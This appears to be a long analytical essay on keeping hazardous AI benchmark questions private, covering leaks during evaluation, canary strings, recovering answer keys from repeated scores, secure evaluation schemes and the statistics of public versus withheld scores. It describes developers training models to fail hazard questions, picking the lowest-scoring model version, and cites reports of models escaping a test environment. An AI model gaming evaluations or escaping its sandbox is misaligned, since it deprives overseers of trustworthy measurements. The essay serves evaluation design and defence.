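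SecureBio then gave virologists questions chosen to match their specialities, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

Scores have since risen. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which got 52.0% on the 322 questions and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its content filters for both assessments, so ordinary users might not get the same answers.

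Filters matter less for models that anyone can download and run. The Beam team tested 13 of these models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test, where experts scored 21.1%. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. These scores can't be compared with results on the full set, but they show that an attacker doesn't need a company's permission to get answers of roughly this quality.

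A model that refuses to answer the published questions can't be used to reconstruct the missing answer key. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a companion test about human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. But attackers can choose another model. Beam scored 61% on the edition of that test used by Beam's developers, who counted refusals as wrong answers, so it must have attempted at least 61% of the questions.

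Withholding the answers would protect even less for many older benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk have rapidly saturated, meaning that models now score close to the maximum. It names the virology test as an exception. Even if the answer key to a saturated test were deleted today, an attacker with a leading model could recreate most of it in an afternoon.

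### What an unconfirmed answer is worth

The best reply to the objection is that the attacker doesn't know which of the model's answers are wrong. A model with 54% accuracy would get about 174 of the 322 virology questions right and 148 wrong, and the wrong answers would probably sound as confident as the right ones. If a task depended on five of its answers and the errors were independent, the chance of all five being right would be 0.54⁵, or under 5%. A published answer key would remove that doubt, except where the key itself is wrong. Withholding the key also prevents outsiders from finding its errors.

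The scoring rule makes this reply look stronger than it is. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one, so judging nine statements out of ten correctly earns nothing. If every question had six statements and a model judged each one independently with 90% accuracy, it would score 0.9⁶, or 53%. By the same calculation, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to about 78% accuracy on single statements. These figures are rough, because the real questions have varying numbers of statements and errors tend to cluster, but an attacker who needs one particular fact probably has better odds than the headline score suggests.

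He can also compare models' answers. In an invented example, he asks two models 100 questions and each gets 54 right. They give the same right answer 45 times, the same wrong answer 15 times and different answers 40 times. If he trusts only the 60 answers on which they agree, he will be right 75% of the time, and he knows which 40 questions to look into further. Models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. SecureBio suspects that models do well on its test because their training data contains the consensus of many experts. When that consensus is wrong, two models that learned it will agree on the wrong answer.

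Without an answer key, an attacker has to test a model's answers by experiment. A brewer whose fermentation has stalled can warm the beer and see within a day whether it restarts. Someone working with a dangerous pathogen would spend far more time and material on each failed attempt, and each attempt would carry some risk of accident or discovery. A key is valuable to an attacker mostly because it spares him these experiments. A hashmark, which publishes hashes of the answers, can therefore be worse than no key if the answers are easy to guess, because the attacker can check a model's suggestions against it with almost no effort.

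Meanwhile, the questions have become more useful to attackers. SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask a model for troubleshooting advice, but thinks that manuals, tutorials and patient chatbots can bring him to the point where he gets stuck. Its test covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. A public list of such questions would warn the novice of those problems in advance and give him expertly worded prompts for a model. Withholding the answers hid the harder part to get when few people had access to an expert, but now that a downloadable model can outscore specialists, a novice may find a well-chosen question harder to get than a plausible answer.

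## How the private items are stored and used

Dangerous questions are safest in a file that nobody opens, but evaluators have to put them to a model to get a score. The model often runs on another organisation's computers, so evaluators usually have to send some of the private material outside their own organisation.

### One question's path through a test

Suppose an independent evaluator holds the brewery's 20 house-yeast questions and wants to try them on a new model before its release. The evaluator keeps the questions, answer keys and explanations in an encrypted file. A script sends the model one question at a time, with its options. Before release, normally only the company that built the model has a copy, so each question goes to that company's servers. The connection is encrypted, but the servers have to decrypt the question before the model can process it. The evaluator compares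 each reply with the answer key and reports the total score.

| Stage | Who can see the material | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The evaluator's staff | A thief, a careless upload or a copy on an old laptop |
| Putting the question to a hosted model | The company that runs the model | The company's logs keep the question and the reply |
| Use of tools | Any search engine or website the model consults | The model types the question into a search box |
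| Grading by a hosted model | The company that runs the grading model | That company's logs keep the rubric |
| Reporting | Everyone who reads the results | Sample questions in the report, or repeated scores that give away the key |

The hosted model is the worst of these leaks because every run sends private items to the company hosting it. Companies have ordinary reasons to log what users type, such as billing customers, fixing faults and catching misuse. Misuse filters are designed to flag questions about dangerous biology, and may pass them to a human reviewer. An evaluator can ask the company to switch off its logs, but can't check from outside that it did.

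A model's reply may be more sensitive than the question. SecureBio asks companies for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training, so it can measure what a person could get by defeating the safeguards. If such a model answers a dangerous question well, the log contains both the question and a good answer.

The evaluator can keep the answer key to a multiple-choice question on its own machines. Open-ended questions are riskier if a language model grades them, because the evaluator has to give the model the rubric. The evaluator can avoid sending the rubric to another company by running a downloadable model on its own machines, though that model may grade less accurately.

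SecureBio also tests models with their tools and in a form as close as possible to the released product. Turning off web search would protect the questions but make the test less realistic. A model that can act on its own might search for the test material. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep answer keys on a machine that the tested model can't reach.

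If a model is downloadable, the evaluator can run the whole test on its own computers, and no other company sees the questions. Pre-release tests of commercial models expose the questions most, and those are the tests that can still affect whether a model is released.

### Which protections depend on a promise

SecureBio controls some of its published practices itself, while others work only if the developer cooperates.

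| Practice | What it rests on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio shares its holdout tasks with no outside organisation | Control of its own files | A hosted model still has to receive the questions |
| It regularly compares scores on holdout tasks and other tasks | Technique | A developer trains on both sets |
| It adds canary strings and looks for leaked tasks | Technique, plus developers' willingness to filter their data | Someone copies a question without the string |
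| It gives firms no solutions or scoring information for its private tests | Control of its own files | A firm works out the answers itself |
| It reports only overall scores | Control of its own reports | A firm gets many scores and compares them |
| Firms may not train on any part of its tests | Contract | A firm breaks the contract and nobody notices |

SecureBio says its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a firm breaks the contract. Withholding the solutions supports this claim, because a firm that secretly kept the questions would still lack the expert answers. But the firm wouldn't need the answers to train its model to fail or refuse those questions.

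The comparison with holdout tasks should catch this, as long as the firm doesn't also have the holdout questions. SecureBio's published practices don't explain how those questions stay private when it runs them on a hosted model. An evaluator could show each company a different part of the holdout, but a comparison based on fewer questions is less precise. Its contract could also require the company to delete the questions. Outsiders would then have to take the terms on trust, since developers usually give outside assessors non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

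SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. Firms may read the final report in advance and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not bad results. SecureBio also removes hazardous material, which it identifies using BioTIER's refusal set or by consulting academics, civil society and governments.

### What a canary string can detect

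Suppose the brewery starts its question file with a canary string of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. It can find public copies of the file by searching the web for the string. To check whether a developer filtered those copies out of its training data, the brewery can give the developer's model the first 16 characters and ask for the rest. The chance of guessing them is one in 16¹⁶, or about one in 18 billion billion, so a model that gets them right was almost certainly trained on the string.

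A model that can complete the canary string may have been trained on the string but not the benchmark items, for example through a web page that quotes it to explain what developers should filter. Failure to complete the string is also weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the items, because models don't memorise all their training data, and a person who copies questions into a forum post will probably omit the string.

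Canary strings offer little protection against a company's own logs, because a string at the top of a file isn't part of the question that the evaluator sends to the model. Adding the string to every question would make it easier for the company to filter its logs, but also easier to pick out the test questions. The model might also recognise them as test questions and answer differently.

### How repeated scores reveal the answer key

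The weakness in Bricman's count-only scheme affects any evaluator that reports a total, because a cheat can change one answer at a time and resubmit. Suppose a private test has 100 four-option questions, and a cheat who has seen them starts with 63 right answers. If changing one answer lowers the score to 62, the old answer was right, and if the score rises to 64, the new one is. If the score stays at 63, both are wrong, and the cheat can find out which of the other two options is right with one more submission.

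Someone who submits answers to a private test of 100 four-choice questions can work out the key by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. If 63 of the original answers were right, confirming each of those takes one submission, and correcting each of the 37 wrong ones takes 1⅔ on average, so the whole key takes about 125 submissions. A company that submits a model instead of a list of answers can do the same if it has logged the questions, because it can program the model to give a chosen reply to each.

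Rounding slows him down less than one might expect. If the evaluator rounds to the nearest 5%, a score of 63 is reported as 65% and a score of 62 as 60%. His score of 63 is just above a rounding boundary, so he can find the 63 right answers by changing each of the 100 answers in turn and seeing which changes lower the reported score. He then changes one of the right answers to a wrong one, so that a single extra right answer will raise the reported score back to 65%, and tries other options for the 37 wrong answers. This takes about 162 submissions in total. If he didn't start at a boundary, he could find one in about seven more submissions by changing large blocks of answers and narrowing down where the reported score changes.

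| What the evaluator reports | Submissions needed for the whole key, starting at a boundary | Most that five submissions can reveal, out of 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | About 125 | 33 bits |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5% | About 162 | 22 bits |
| Pass or fail | About 162 | 5 bits |

A limit on submissions works much better. From five exact scores, the cheat can learn at most a sixth of the answer key, or about a ninth if the scores are rounded. The evaluator could also mark each submission on a fresh random half of the questions. Changing one answer would then move the score by about one point on average, while the choice of questions alone would typically move it by about five. But honest developers would also get these noisier scores.

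A company can also get a misleading score without trying to recover the key. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 60% of such questions right in the long run, and releases the one with the lowest score on the hazard benchmark. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the lowest score will average about 51% by chance, compared with about 56% if there are only three versions. Evaluators can prevent most of this by testing only the version the company intends to release, or by reporting how many versions they tested.

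### Copies for vetted researchers

If an evaluator keeps all the items to itself, nobody else can repeat its tests. It can instead give copies to researchers it trusts, as SecureBio does with BioTIER, but then every recipient has to protect the items at the same stages. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the set in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with five recipients and about 33% with 20. The evaluator can put a different canary string in each copy, which may identify the source of a leak but can't undo it.

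Someone also has to decide who qualifies for access, and many benchmark teams have no staff for this. In *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, Gottron and Shea (2012) ask who would store sensitive research in general, how that body would judge current and future applicants, what penalty would stop recipients from passing the material on or revealing it in a later paper, and how researchers in other countries could get it. They were writing about two influenza papers. The US government had promised restricted access to these papers but did not manage to set it up in time.

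### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, two groups with US government funding submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam had each produced altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. The details might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature or help someone make one. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

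The journals, *Science* and *Nature*, didn't have to follow the advice. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider leaving out the details, but only if influenza researchers and health officials could get them some other way. In December 2011 the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, announced that the government was setting up secure access for people with a legitimate need.

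The government could have started work earlier on a system for sharing sensitive results with vetted users. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that a researcher named Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years before, and that he and his colleagues concluded the government would need such a system. They told the board, to no effect. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job".

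Export law was also an obstacle. US rules exempted freely publishable research, but Gottron and Shea explain that research lost the exemption if the government required a security review before publication. The researchers might then need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague, even one working in the United States. CTV News reported that export-control laws would have made it impossible to share the data left out of the two papers. Benchmark authors who withhold items for security reasons and then share them abroad should check for a similar problem.

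In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 participants, including influenza researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), rejected redaction for these two papers because health officials needed the information urgently and nobody could quickly build and regulate a system for sharing it. Some participants added that redaction would hide little, since the methods were well known and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

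When the board met again in late March, the government told it that the search for a secure system was continuing. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled out redaction, so the members could vote only for full publication or none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

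The board's own account gives other reasons for the reversal. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that redaction could damage international cooperation. In *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), Keim told the Senate that many members left a classified briefing with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse. He didn't mention the missing system. But CTV News quoted an unnamed member as saying the board would have preferred to stick with redaction, and Gottron and Shea write that practical doubts about limited distribution helped prompt the second review. They add that the board never ranked its reasons.

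Most likely, the lack of a sharing system ruled out the compromise, and the new evidence then persuaded most members to publish the papers instead of suppressing them. A working system might have made no difference to Kawaoka's paper, which even the six dissenters were willing to see published in full. It could well have changed the result for Fouchier's, since a member with doubts about it had no middle option. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that one of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had stacked the meeting in favour of publication, which the National Institutes of Health denied. Both the majority and the minority thought the government still needed a way to share sensitive results.

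Benchmark authors can avoid the board's situation by arranging access before they announce that they are withholding anything. Their problem is also easier in one respect, because a developer who wants to know how a model performs needs only the score, while health officials had to read the influenza details to use them.

### Bringing the model to the questions

One organisation can keep the questions private and test models that others submit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests, scores every model in the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. It wants to prevent contamination and to use data that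 its owners don't want to distribute publicly.

If the brewery gave its questions to such a programme, it would have to trust NIST but not each company or laboratory. This holds only if the model runs on machines that NIST controls, because sending the questions to a company's servers would again expose them through the company's logs. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted models as well as data, which suggests that companies hand over the model itself.

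NIST says it will protect both as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. That protection may not be enough for questions that could help start a pandemic. One of NIST's aims for the finished programme is adequate security for operational data in this category, so data providers have reason to ask how much of that security already exists.

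AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles), genomics and events in videos, and none is a hazard benchmark. NIST plans to add very few tests at first and hopes eventually to have hundreds. The public leaderboard names each model and gives its score on each task. NIST would probably have to change this for a hazard benchmark, because an attacker could use the scores to choose a model. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part.

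### Computing on questions that nobody can read

A company may be unwilling to give its most valuable model to anyone, even a government agency. The evaluator and the company then each have something that the other must not see. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March between NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. They plan to study how to test AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The announcement did not include any results.

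CAISI and OpenMined will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes PySyft as a tool with which researchers can analyse non-public data without seeing it or getting a copy. In a simple version, the researcher sends a program to the data holder, who checks it, runs it and sends back only the result. For a benchmark, this would hide the questions from the researcher, but the data holder would still need a copy of the model.

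Special hardware can hide both the questions and the model. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. The evaluator would send in encrypted questions, the company would send in an encrypted model, and only the score would come out. The evaluator and the company would both have to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the chip could expose both the questions and the model.

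Another technique, secret sharing, splits each number between two computers so that neither can read it. To hide a 7, the evaluator might send 12 to one computer and −5 to the other. To multiply the hidden number by 3, each computer multiplies its own share, and the results, 36 and −15, add up to 21. Real systems use very large random numbers, so that one share gives no hint of the original. A language model turns its input into numbers and then mostly multiplies and adds them, so in principle this could work for a whole test. But some steps require the computers to exchange messages, and a large model needs so many messages that the test becomes very slow.

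With any of these techniques, the evaluator also has to restrict the output, because a malicious program could copy the questions into its results. Even if the evaluator releases only the score, a company that can run the test an unlimited number of times can recover the answer key one answer at a time.

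## Whether scores on the public portion can stand for the whole

Most researchers can run only the public part of a partly released benchmark, and they treat the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the withheld questions too. The estimate is good if the withheld questions are about as hard for the model as the public ones, and if nobody has trained the model to answer the public ones correctly or to get them wrong.

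### WMDP's test with the 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues used the 122 biology questions they had withheld to test whether the public set was a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They tested the same models on both sets in the same format and counted the most probable letter from A to D as the model's answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. They then used unlearning to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and repeated the tests on both sets.

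The first version of the paper did this with two downloadable models, ZEPHYR-7B and the larger YI-34B. Its unlearning method, CUT, trained each model further on biology papers, pushing its internal activity towards that of a model acting as a novice. CUT also trained each model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which kept the rest of the model roughly unchanged. The table gives the public biology scores, with the 95% margin of error each score would have on a set of only 122 questions.

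| Model | Public score before unlearning | Margin on 122 questions | Public score after unlearning | Margin on 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEPHYR-7B | 65.5% | ±8.4 points | 29.3% | ±8.1 points |
| YI-34B | 76.3% | ±7.5 points | 30.9% | ±8.2 points |

In all four cases, Li and colleagues found similar accuracy on the withheld questions. They show those scores in a chart but give no figures in the text. A later version of the paper reaches the same conclusion. It uses the smaller public set of 1,273 biology questions and a revised method called RMU, and it reports results on the withheld set only for ZEPHYR-7B.

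The match in scores before unlearning suggests that the 122 questions were not much harder for these two models than the public ones. Contamination can't explain the match, because both models date from 2023 and WMDP came out in 2024.

The margins of error matter if the claim goes beyond the 122 withheld questions. Those questions are the entire withheld set, so a model's score on them is exact. But calling WMDP a proxy for hazardous knowledge in general means treating the 122 as a sample of all the questions that experts would consider too dangerous to publish. ZEPHYR-7B could then have scored anywhere from 57% to 74% on the withheld set without giving much reason to doubt that publishable questions and those too dangerous to publish are equally hard.

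Two models are also too few to predict a third reliably. Suppose one model scored two points higher on the withheld items than on the public ones, and the other scored two points lower. The usual 95% prediction interval for the gap in a third model would be ±44 points, because two results give a very poor estimate of how much the gap varies. If ten models had gaps with the same standard deviation, the interval would shrink to about ±7 points.

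The models were also weak by current standards. Such tests tend to use weak models because researchers can run them on machines they control, as Li and colleagues could with ZEPHYR-7B and YI-34B. They also tested GPT-4 on the public questions, but to get its score on the withheld questions they would have had to send those questions to OpenAI. The best commercial models are therefore the hardest to check, although they are the ones for which people most want to know whether the public score is a fair guide.

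The results after unlearning support the narrower claim that unlearning also affected the knowledge tested by the withheld items. ZEPHYR-7B's public score fell by 36 points. If its withheld score fell by about as much, that drop was around six times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

But CUT also removed a lot of general virology knowledge. On the virology questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, ZEPHYR-7B fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance, while its college biology score hardly changed. A method that removes introductory virology will lower scores on almost any set of virology questions, dangerous or not. CUT also used papers that the question writers had used as sources to determine what to remove. If those included the sources for the 122 withheld questions, CUT directly used the material it was supposed to generalise to.

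A more demanding test would use an unlearning method precise enough to leave the model's knowledge of introductory virology intact. If the withheld score still fell along with the public one, that would be good evidence that the two sets require the same specialised knowledge.

### Why one total is not enough

An evaluator with access to both sets might be tempted to publish a single score for the whole benchmark. That score is a weighted mean of the two parts:

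full score = (n₁ × public score + n₂ × withheld score) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of public and withheld questions. With 1,273 public biology questions and 122 withheld ones, the public score gets 91.3% of the weight and the withheld score 8.7%. A model that scored 65% on the public set and 45% on the withheld set would have a full score of 63.3%, only 1.7 points below its public score. Even if it guessed at random on every withheld question, its full score would fall only to 61.5%.

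A reader who has the total and public scores can calculate the withheld score by multiplying the total by 11.4 and subtracting 10.4 times the public score, but this also multiplies any rounding errors. If the evaluator rounded both scores to the nearest whole percent, the calculated score could be off by up to 11 percentage points in either direction. With one decimal place, it could be off by about one point.

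Counting every question equally also gives the least weight to the questions reviewers considered most dangerous. If an evaluator instead gave each set half the weight, a 20-point gap between the sets would move the total by 10 points. But the margin at a score of 65% would widen from ±2.5 points to about ±4.4, and the choice of weights would be a matter of opinion. Publishing two scores, each with its number of questions and its margin, is simpler.

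### What a gap between the two scores can mean

Suppose a new model scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on those withheld as hazardous. The withheld questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the public ones in training. If the test accepts written answers, the model may have refused some of the withheld questions, which are more likely to trigger its safeguards. The evaluator can count refusals in each set, but can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination using the two scores alone.

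A random holdout can, because it is as hard as the public set, apart from chance, and as private as the hazard-withheld set. The total gap then splits into two parts:

public − hazard-withheld = (public − random holdout) + (random holdout − hazard-withheld)

The first difference on the right measures the effect of publication, and the second measures the effect of the content. The table gives invented results for a model that answers every question.

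| Public | Random holdout | Hazard-withheld | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60% | The withheld subjects are harder for the model |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | The model trained on the public questions |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | Both, with about 10 points from each |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | The developer trained the model to fail the public questions |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | Unlearning removed the milder knowledge and left the dangerous knowledge |

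The last row is the most worrying because the score on the random holdout matches the public score, and only the hazard-withheld set reveals the problem. SecureBio's regular comparison of holdout tasks with other tasks would detect the problems in the second and fourth rows. Detecting the one in the last row requires testing on dangerous questions.

Selecting individual questions at random only works if the questions are unrelated. If the brewery wrote five questions about the same stalled ale, published four and withheld one, a model that trained on the four would probably get the fifth right too. The holdout would then understate contamination. The brewery should randomly choose whole groups of related questions to withhold.

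Li and colleagues have not described a random holdout for WMDP, but the two older models' scores partly make up for this. Those models could not have seen the public questions, and they scored about the same on the public and withheld sets. If a 2026 model scored 20 points lower on the withheld set, it would be hard to attribute the gap to question difficulty alone. The gap could come from contamination, or from the developer filtering the most dangerous biology out of the training data, which would be good news. A random holdout would distinguish these two explanations, because filtering would leave the score on it close to the public score.

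### Faults that raise both scores

Some faults produce no gap between the public and withheld scores. Li and colleagues warn that their biology questions may over-represent memorised facts, because the writers drew many of them from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model that remembers a sentence from such a paper can answer the question without understanding the subject. If the withheld questions came from similar papers, memorisation raises both scores. Li and colleagues suggest using papers published after a model's training data ends, which would test understanding better but require question writers to keep producing new questions.

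Clues in the wording can do the same. In many multiple-choice tests, the correct option tends to be the longest, because the writer adds details to make sure it is right. Suppose a fifth of the brewery's questions have this clue. A model that knows nothing about beer but has learned to choose the longest option would get those right and guess the rest, scoring 40% instead of 25%. If the same people wrote both sets, the model would score about 40% on each, and the agreement would look like evidence that the public set was a good proxy.

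Authors can check for such clues by giving a model the four options without the question. If it still scores well above 25%, the wording reveals some of the answers. This matters most when researchers want to prove that a model lacks certain knowledge, as *Deep Ignorance* did by filtering training data. A model that knew no virology could still score well by using clues in the wording, which would make the filter seem less effective than it was.

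### How large a gap has to be

The size of the smaller set limits what anyone can detect. If a model answers about half the questions correctly, the standard error of the gap between two separate sets is

0.5 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For sets of 1,273 and 122 questions, the standard error is 4.7 points. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. That requires a real gap of 2.8 times the standard error, or about 13 points. A real gap of 10 points would be detected only 56% of the time, and one of 5 points 18%.

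Contamination has to be extensive to produce a gap of that size. Suppose a model could answer half of the public questions correctly without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It would have got half of those right anyway, so its score rises by only 10 percentage points. The comparison would miss this almost half the time. To be detected reliably, the model would have to memorise about a quarter of the public set.

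Adding public questions barely helps to detect smaller gaps between public and withheld scores. Even with an unlimited number of public questions and 122 withheld ones, we could reliably detect only gaps of 12.7 points or more. Running the test repeatedly averages out randomness in the model's answers, but it can't correct for having too few questions.

More withheld questions help, but the number needed rises quickly as the gap to be detected shrinks. With 1,273 public questions, an evaluator would need 232 withheld questions to detect a 10-point gap reliably and about 2,050 to detect a 5-point gap. When questions are withheld because they are dangerous, a larger set means writing and storing more of them, and a leak would do more damage. It would be hard to justify writing another 1,900 dangerous biology questions to learn whether a gap is 5 points or zero.

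Authors can enlarge a random holdout without writing anything dangerous, but each question they add to it leaves one fewer for other researchers to use. The table shows this trade-off for WMDP's 1,273 publishable biology questions.

| Questions in the random holdout | Questions left to publish | Smallest gap the comparison reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 1,151 | 13.3 points |
| 255 (a fifth) | 1,018 | 9.8 points |
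| 637 (half) | 636 | 7.9 points |

Withholding a fifth of the questions looks like a reasonable compromise, since withholding half would remove another 382 from the public set and improve detection by only two points. The comparison between the random holdout and the hazard-withheld set is less precise because the sets have just 255 and 122 questions, so it reliably detects only gaps of about 15 points or more. If the public and random scores agree closely, the evaluator has little reason to suspect contamination and can combine those two sets before comparing them with the hazard-withheld set, which lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap to about 13 points.

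### When the public part has a different mix

Removing questions can change the mix of subjects, which can move the score even if no single question is unusually hard. A recent cybersecurity benchmark shows this effect, although its subset was chosen to make marking reliable rather than to keep anything from attackers.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 three-phase tasks around known software vulnerabilities. The model must find and explain a flaw, then produce a proof of concept that triggers it, then write an exploit that uses it for an attack. They developed automatic checks for success in 401 of the 1,290 phases. They report success rates only on this validated subset, and refusal rates on the whole benchmark.

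The tasks come from four sources: Vulhub (flaws in web applications and services), Exploit-DB (flaws with published exploits), CyberGym (memory errors from crash reports), and CyBench (competition puzzles). The proportions from each source are very different in the validated subset and the full set.

| Source | Share of all 430 tasks | Share of the 190 validated explanations | Share of the 125 validated proofs of concept | Share of the 86 validated exploits |
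|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulhub | 48% | 14% | 35% | 70% |
| Exploit-DB | 31% | 42% | 59% | 20% |
| CyberGym | 17% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| CyBench | 3% | 7% | 6% | 10% |

Suppose a model can explain 40% of the Vulhub flaws and 70% of the others. It would score 55.6% on the full set of explanation tasks and 65.7% on the validated ones, only because Vulhub tasks make up a smaller share of the validated set. With the same success rates on exploit tasks, where Vulhub is over-represented in the validated set, its validated score would be 49.1%.

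If readers know both mixes, they can correct for this by calculating a score for each source and weighting it by that source's share of the full set. In the example, this brings the score from 65.7% back to 55.6%, but it widens the margin of error from ±6.6 to ±9.6 points because 27 Vulhub tasks stand in for 207. The correction can't account for proofs of concept or exploits from CyberGym, because the validated subset contains none.

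If reviewers remove some questions from every topic in a hazard benchmark, outsiders can reweight the rest to match the full benchmark's mix of topics, as long as the authors publish how many questions each topic originally had. Reweighting can't make up for a topic that reviewers remove entirely. But detailed counts would guide attackers too, so the authors could publish counts for broad categories only.

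Saebo and colleagues also report a case in which the choice of tasks changed a real score. To test whether a stated purpose, such as a lab assignment, would change how models respond, they chose 50 tasks from the validated set to cover every level of risk. With no stated purpose, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to 53.4% of the safe requests in this sample, compared with 37.6% of those in the full benchmark.

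The safe requests were all the explanation tasks and the less dangerous proofs of concept. On the full benchmark, Opus 5.5 refused every proof of concept, so it must have accepted about 51% of the explanation tasks. The percentages for the sample are consistent with 73 safe requests. If the model again refused every proof of concept, it accepted about 78% of the sample's 50 explanation tasks. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. The format may explain part of it, because the validated explanation tasks name the files to search and ask for a structured answer. Anyone who saw only the 50 tasks would considerably overestimate how willing the model was to help with defensive work across the whole benchmark.

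### Comparing versions and reports

Removing questions after release has the same effect as withholding them beforehand. WMDP had shrunk from 4,157 questions to 3,668 by the time Li and colleagues published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The biology set had lost 247 questions, or 16%, and the cybersecurity and chemistry sets had lost a combined 242.

If a model did 20 points worse on the 247 deleted biology questions than on the others, deleting them would raise its score by just over three points. ZEPHYR-7B got 65.5% on the original set, or about 996 questions right. Without knowing which ones, a reader can only place its score on the remaining 1,273 between 58.8%, if it got every deleted question right, and 78.2%, if it got them all wrong. The true change is probably small, but it could still matter because many papers on unlearning compare methods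 that differ by only a few points.

If researchers publish which public questions each model got right, anyone can recalculate an old score on the new set without running the old model again. This is useful because nobody can test a commercial model after the company retires it. The old score can't be converted if researchers publish only the total.

Questions withdrawn after release, like the cybersecurity questions deleted from WMDP in April 2024, should not go into a private holdout. Copies may already be in training data, so the holdout and public scores could agree because a model has trained on both sets of questions, even if the public portion doesn't represent the whole.

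Two reports can give different scores even if they use the same version. The Virology Capabilities Test has sets of 322, 279 and 107 questions, and developers have published scores on more than one of them. A company with results on several sets can report the one that looks best. Scores also depend on how the questions are asked. Li and colleagues used standard software to format their prompts, because models are sensitive to wording, and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. A company that makes its model write out an answer and counts refusals as wrong could get a much lower score from a model with the same knowledge.

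A single paper can contain two scores for what looks like the same test. In the first version of the WMDP paper, after unlearning with an older method, SCRUB, ZEPHYR-7B scores 45.2% on biology in the main results but 43.4% in the detailed results. Its conversation score is 7.09 in one set and 1.43 in the other. The two sets probably come from different settings of SCRUB. A two-point difference between separate reports therefore means very little unless both used the same questions, prompts and settings.

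### Methods tuned to the public questions

Researchers developing unlearning methods have to choose settings, and the public WMDP score is the obvious guide. Li and colleagues searched 36 combinations of settings for one rival to their own method. If all 36 left a model with a true score of 30%, and their errors were independent, the lowest measured score on 1,273 questions would be about 27% by luck. That distortion is small, but a larger one arises if a method lowers scores on WMDP-style questions without removing the knowledge behind them.

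For example, a method could make a model choose letters at random whenever it was given a multiple-choice question on virology. Its WMDP score would fall to 25%, and so would its scores on the random holdout and the hazard-withheld set, because their questions have the same format. The model might still explain the same facts if asked in ordinary sentences. Dividing the questions into public and private sets cannot reveal this, so the evaluator needs some questions in a different format.

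Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's internal activity. They trained it on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half, where it did only slightly better than guessing. But when they trained an unlearned model on more cybersecurity text, its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. A low public score can therefore mean that the knowledge is hard to reach rather than permanently removed.

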